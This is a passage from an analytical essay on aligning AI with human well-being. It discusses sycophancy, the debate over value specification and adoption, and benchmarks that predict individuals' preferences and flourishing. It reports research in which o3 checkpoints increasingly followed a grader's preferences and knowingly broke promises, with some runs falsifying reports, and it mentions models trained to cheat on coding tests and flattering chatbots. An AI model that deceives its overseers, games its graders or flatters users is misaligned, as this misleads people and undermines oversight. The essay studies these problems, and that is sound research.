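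The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would switch at once, so the model shows that a feed can be bad without bad incentives. The GPT-4o episode also looks mostly like a failure of specification. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, at some embarrassment, even though its trial users had liked it. That doesn't fit the simple story that a company knowingly harms people because they keep coming back. It doesn't prove good motives either, since public complaints about a flattering chatbot are also bad for business.

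Cheng and colleagues think incentives will make sycophancy persist, because people prefer it and return to it. But their experiments measured users' preferences, not how companies respond to them. Stray and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that companies always lose by doing better. Their rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so at least on X, the existing algorithm wasn't maximising the time people spent there.

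In practice the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because incentives affect which measures people develop. Recording a click costs nothing, but to find out that its product makes people slightly lonelier, a company would have to pay hundreds of customers to stop using it. OpenAI helped run Fang and colleagues' trial, so companies sometimes look for bad news, but they have more reason to look for good news. Philosophers of well-being have a different problem, since they still disagree even though nobody's revenue depends on whether hedonism is true.

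### What this says about more capable systems

Training systems on short-term approval made them better at getting it, but the things people care about over months got worse or failed to improve. There is no obvious reason for this to change as systems become more capable, unless developers train them on a different measure. The models in these experiments were not the most capable at the time, and Kirk and colleagues used one far smaller than the leading systems.

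Other lessons are harder to apply to advanced AI. Carroll and colleagues model the risk that a system will plan to turn its users into people who click more, but a feed that predicts Mara's next click doesn't plan to change her. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship, though nobody had trained the chatbot to do that. The trial shows that people's preferences can shift in a month, but not how far a system trained to shift them could do so.

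The harms were also small or easy to reverse. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice within a weekend. Nobody would notice an increase in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation without a randomised trial. A more capable system that learned from approval might well drop the crude flattery, which people dislike once they notice it, and keep any harmful behaviour they don't notice. Its ratings would then improve, and developers could conclude that they had fixed the problem.

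The behaviour of a deployed product also cannot show why it went wrong. The updated GPT-4o may have lacked an accurate representation of the difference between flattery and help, or it may have had one and flattered people anyway because training had rewarded flattery. A better specification would help with the first problem but might do little for the second, which is a problem of adoption. To distinguish the two, researchers have to test how a model represents people's interests separately from how it behaves, and check whether training has taught it to seek reward for its own sake.

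## Tests of language models: knowing what people value and acting on it

In Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump thought experiment, a device throws a user's trapped mother into the air because the user asked only for her to be far away. A good language model given the same request would almost certainly recognise that the user wants her alive and unhurt. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, people have argued about whether this makes value learning easier than early alignment writers expected. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between what a system can predict about people's values, what it can usefully tell them, and what it will pursue.

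### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never doubted that a superintelligent system could understand human values. He thinks they expected it to be hard both to write down a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get a system to care about maximising it.

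Barnett claims that GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the specification half. It gave people reasonable answers when they asked whether an outcome was good or bad, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Developers could therefore in principle use a model like GPT-4 to score another system's plans. Barnett sets the standard at average human judgement, which he thinks is fair because the burning-building story was about the judgements the user's own brain would make, rather than an ideal set of values that nobody has access to.

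He also collects evidence that the institute had expected more trouble. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. The timing matters because a model that understands ordinary speech can help specify goals only if it is built before the dangerous systems are.

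In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel makes a more general version of the point, similar to Grace's comparison with faces. He says AI systems have learned to do things nobody can specify exactly, such as flying a helicopter, so it is unclear why learning human preferences should be different.

Barnett seems right about ordinary cases, where developers no longer have to write "and don't burn her" by hand. But average human judgement is a low standard for Mara's evenings, since thoughtful people disagree about them. A model that matches ordinary judgement will reproduce that disagreement or favour one side. We also don't yet know how accurate such a model's scores remain when a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest.

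### What the replies establish

Yudkowsky made clear in a 2024 note on the parable that he was worried about what a system wants, not what it can predict. In an exchange with Barnett that year, he added that even a perfect measure of value would not solve the problem, because nobody can put a function directly into a system's goals. The measure has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button to show approval. A system that wants the button pressed may discover that drugging the person works better than pleasing them.

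Barnett answered that he expects people to keep control of the button, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and simpler AI tools can help with the checking. He also pointed out that he had only claimed progress on specification. Yudkowsky's objection is about adoption, so the two are closer on specification than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Bensinger expects adoption to be the harder part because training for accurate predictions tends to remove false beliefs but does not correct wrong preferences in the same way. A system with false beliefs about chemistry or the economy makes bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind those beliefs will usually cause trouble elsewhere too. But a system can be excellent at chemistry and economics without caring about anybody. Developers can teach a system to reason well and leave it to work out the facts, but they have to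 instil the right goals directly, and complicated goals give them more to get wrong.

One reader objected that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the examples reward considerate behaviour, training penalises a system as much for being inconsiderate as for being mistaken. Training also corrects subtler faults as the system improves. For example, once a system has learned never to lie, training will next penalise it for telling a murderer where the victim is hiding.

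Bensinger replied with the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. If the system infers that pleasing its trainers now will let it calculate more digits later, it will behave just as a considerate system would, and training will not favour one over the other. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which many goals fit the same behaviour. The objection shows that training can shape behaviour in great detail, and Bensinger's reply shows why good behaviour in training does not settle what produced it. Neither argument can establish without evidence which motives training tends to produce.

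### Predicting one person's answers

Barnett's evidence mostly concerned values that nearly everyone shares. An assistant for Mara also has to know how she differs from other people. Researchers test this ability with "digital twins", giving a language model a record of one person's answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

People don't answer perfectly consistently, so the usual human baseline is how well they match their own answers when asked again later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the best-known results, from Joon Sung Park and co-authors, who built twins from long interviews. On a general social survey, the twins predicted people's answers 83 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later, or 86 per cent with survey data added. A model given only demographic facts scored 74 per cent. On economic games, in which people made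 choices about money, the twins scored 66 per cent.

Twin-2K-500 is a survey in which about 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that digital twins built from it were 71.7 per cent accurate, which was 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. These figures imply that people matched their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time.

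A model can achieve much of such a score by knowing what people in general are like, so a high score doesn't show that it knows the individual well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same survey to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from online privacy to hiring algorithms. They compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 gets 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, where 1 would be perfect.

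| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing. They raised the correlation more, and on some questions much more. When people rated how much they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographic facts to 0.56 with the full record, while accuracy hardly changed. A twin could then correctly predict that Mara feels less in control than her sister but still misjudge how much control each of them feels she has.

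The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied more than a generic model's would, but much less than people's did. They reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than their human counterparts, showed better quantitative judgement, and seemed more inclined to give socially desirable answers. A twin of Mara might therefore capture that she talks about reading in the morning but miss that she picks up the phone at night. An assistant that consulted this twin would then be using an idealised version of her preferences, even though nobody had decided that it should.

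Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Organising the information about a person well seems to help a little. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) used two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, to predict 100 people's answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points when they added a summary of what each person valued, such as their attitudes to risk, spending and generosity, to a profile of the person's background and way of deciding. The gain came from questions about what people would buy. Letting the model draw bolder inferences about the person made no detectable difference.

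Personality tests show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models often achieve a low average error by staying close to the typical score, so their estimates are poor for people whose traits are unusually strong or weak. Only a few combinations of model and trait did clearly better. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but a limited one.

Knowing which answer a particular user would prefer is closer to an assistant's job. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of the leading models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 per cent accuracy in every domain, including lifestyle and personal development, although near-perfect scores were possible. Developers who rely on average ratings may not notice such failures. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared individual users' rankings of language models with the overall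 ranking and found an average correlation of only 0.04 by one standard method and 0.43 by another. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each user supplies far fewer ratings than the whole group. Even so, the overall ranking is a poor guide to which model Mara would choose.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries from facts such as their income, health and marital status. They compared each prediction with the life satisfaction the person had reported in the World Values Survey, which covered 64,000 people. The models were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary statistical regression was wrong by 1.37.

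The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey. The models were also mostly small, and newer systems have since overtaken them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The kinds of mistakes they made are more informative. Three of the four models treated education as a strong source of satisfaction, although it matters little once income and similar factors are taken into account. All four gave too little weight to how free people felt and too much to unemployment and poor health. Their largest errors were about the least satisfied people, whom an assistant would most need to understand.

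Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how people talk about happiness. To test this, they gave the models invented research findings about pairs of absurd things, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. In each pair, one was said to go with high life satisfaction and the other with low. Three of the models then adjusted their predictions for new descriptions gradually, according to how closely the wording resembled the invented examples. This is a sensible way to guess without other evidence, but it means that a model may repeat a popular belief about well-being even where surveys contradict it.

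### Scoring advice for its effect on flourishing

Other researchers have tried to score whether a model's answers would help someone live well. The most developed attempt is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues built for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, and described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas of life. Five come from VanderWeele's flourishing scale and a sixth, financial stability, comes from an extended version. The designers added the seventh, faith and spirituality, because of research by the Barna Group, which studies religion, and because faith is central to many people's lives, though VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

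More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers and come largely from existing exams. The health questions, for example, test anatomy, medicine and nutrition, so a model can raise its flourishing score by learning more anatomy.

The remaining questions ask for advice. Other language models, acting as expert judges, score each answer using 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person could act on the advice. An answer that defers to someone else or declines to respond gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. So if Mara asked how to spend her evenings, an assistant that left the decision to her could score very badly, even though that may be the best response.

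The benchmark multiplies scores together and takes a root, so that a high mark in one area can't hide a low one elsewhere. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 72 out of 100. It scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. Leaving faith out of the calculation would have raised its total to 78:

(87 × 79 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/6) ≈ 78

So one contested decision about what flourishing includes made a difference of six points, about the same as the gap between the scores of o3 and the models that came fourth. No people took the test, so there is no human score to compare with. The designers set 90 as the mark of good alignment and call this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

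By June 2026 the best of 36 models scored 83 or 84, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026). Some of that rise may be unrelated to flourishing. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, one of the top models, are public and do not change, yet its score rose between December and June, partly because the judges started to count more of its answers as relevant to faith and meaning. Gloo does not know why. Over the same period, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83 to 37 per cent.

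Gloo also scores the models against a Christian idea of flourishing, under the same seven headings. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower on that version. Gloo reports that none scored above 78 and that faith averaged 50. A Buddhist or a hedonist could write a third version and get a third ranking. The designers say openly whose account of a good life they are using, which is a strength of their approach.

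Two other tests focus more closely on behaviour that experts consider risky. The rules in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) come from sessions with over 30 psychologists and discussions with safety staff at AI companies. One rule concerns chatbots that present themselves as human. The paper does not claim that breaking a rule in a single reply harms anyone. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) also start from experts' lists of good and bad effects, and look for them in six-turn conversations between models and simulated teenagers and adults. With simulated users, researchers can run many conversations without putting anyone at risk, but they cannot measure whether a real person is lonelier or sleeping better a month later.

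These tests therefore measure whether a model agrees with what a person will say or with a designer's account of good advice. This agreement matters, because a model that cannot predict Mara's answers is unlikely to know what is good for her. But to demonstrate insight, a model would have to be right where she or the experts were wrong. Researchers could test this by asking a model, the person and a close friend to predict which of two routines will suit the person better. They would then assign the routine at random and follow the person for several months. The result would still depend on how they measured "better", but they could restrict the test to cases where sleep, mood, friendships and the person's own later verdict all lead to the same conclusion, because every plausible theory of well-being would then agree.

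### When a model knows but does something else

A model that passed that test might still use what it knows for some other purpose, such as getting a high score. When an automated grader scores a model in reinforcement learning, the model can learn to do either what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The model's behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

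Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to pull them apart:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round.
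3. They gave both copies the same tasks and checked whose preference each one followed.

The documents must describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because if they described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might reasonably infer that users share it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the instructions, because models sometimes recognise this set-up as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

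The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Most tests used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leaders or European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

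Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

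The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only in that situation would have concluded that training had improved its character. Its broken promises were not due to ignorance. In one transcript, the model's reasoning noted that the company's leaders regard a broken promise as a serious failure and described its own plan as "explicit deception." The model then carried out the plan. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

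To check the method, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom a copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because its training had not fully worked. The team also checked the method on models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the figure rose from 2 to 15.

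The evidence that this tendency grows during training still comes from a single run of one model family. Safety training, which companies do before releasing a model, might reduce the tendency. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Most tasks were short, and training a model on fictional documents could change it in ways the researchers didn't intend. They also had to adjust the method a good deal before it worked, so finding nothing in another company's model would not be very reassuring.

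The problem may be wider. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader it had not mentioned. A model must be aware of a grader to want to please it, but it can be aware of one without wanting to please it. Bensinger's worry about motives that cannot be told apart in training now has at least one measured example, in a system much less capable than a superintelligence.

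### What a perfect theory of well-being would add

If philosophers found the correct theory of well-being and everyone accepted it, developers could replace the benchmark's 25 questions with better ones and stop using users' approval as a stand-in for what is good for them. They would know which facts about Mara to collect and how to weigh her sleep against her fun. Auditors could judge an assistant's advice by a standard that did not come from the company selling the assistant.

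The theory would also help a little with adoption. When a grader rewards something other than what developers intend, training pushes the model away from their intentions. A grader that applied the correct theory would reward the wrong thing less often. Much of the pressure would remain, because the grader would still have to judge from evidence, which can mislead. If the grader relied on reports, for example, a model could earn full marks by falsely reporting that Mara had spent a lovely evening with a friend.

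Bensinger's problem would remain even if the grader never made a mistake. An assistant that cares about Mara and one that cares about its scores would both give her perfect advice throughout training, but they might act differently once nobody is scoring them. A better theory of what is good for Mara cannot show which assistant she has, because it does not explain how a particular neural network came to act as it does. Finding that out takes other research, such as the study of o3 or work on models' internal activity.

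### Helping people work it out for themselves

A capable model might be useful to Mara long before anyone has a complete theory. It could record how she sleeps and feels after different evenings, and notice that she regrets scrolling only when she has work the next day. It could also make the best case for both the phone and the book, and ask what she hopes to get from each. Psychologists and users both seem to value this kind of help. *EUDAIMONIA* draws on a study of daily chatbot users in three countries, which found that feeling more in control of their lives was central to how they benefited.

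The model's own leanings could shape the conclusion. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how persistently models worked depended on who would receive the money. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' values with those of people in the World Values Survey, and finds that most leading models come closest to a type that accounts for only 10.5 per cent of respondents. An uncommon outlook is not necessarily bad, but if millions of people think through their lives with the help of a few models, they could drift towards the same minority view of what makes a life good, each believing that they had reached it alone. A model that sought approval would also be biased towards whatever conclusion Mara hoped for.

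Mara can protect herself best when she can check the model's claims. If it predicts that she will sleep an hour longer without the phone, she can try this for two weeks, see whether it was right, and adjust her trust in its next prediction. She has no such test for the claim that an evening with a good novel is worth more than an equally pleasant one with her feed. Philosophers who use these models face the same limit. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, but no comparable method can verify that the experience machine refutes hedonism. Models may well produce new arguments on such questions, and people will have to judge them as they judge each other's.
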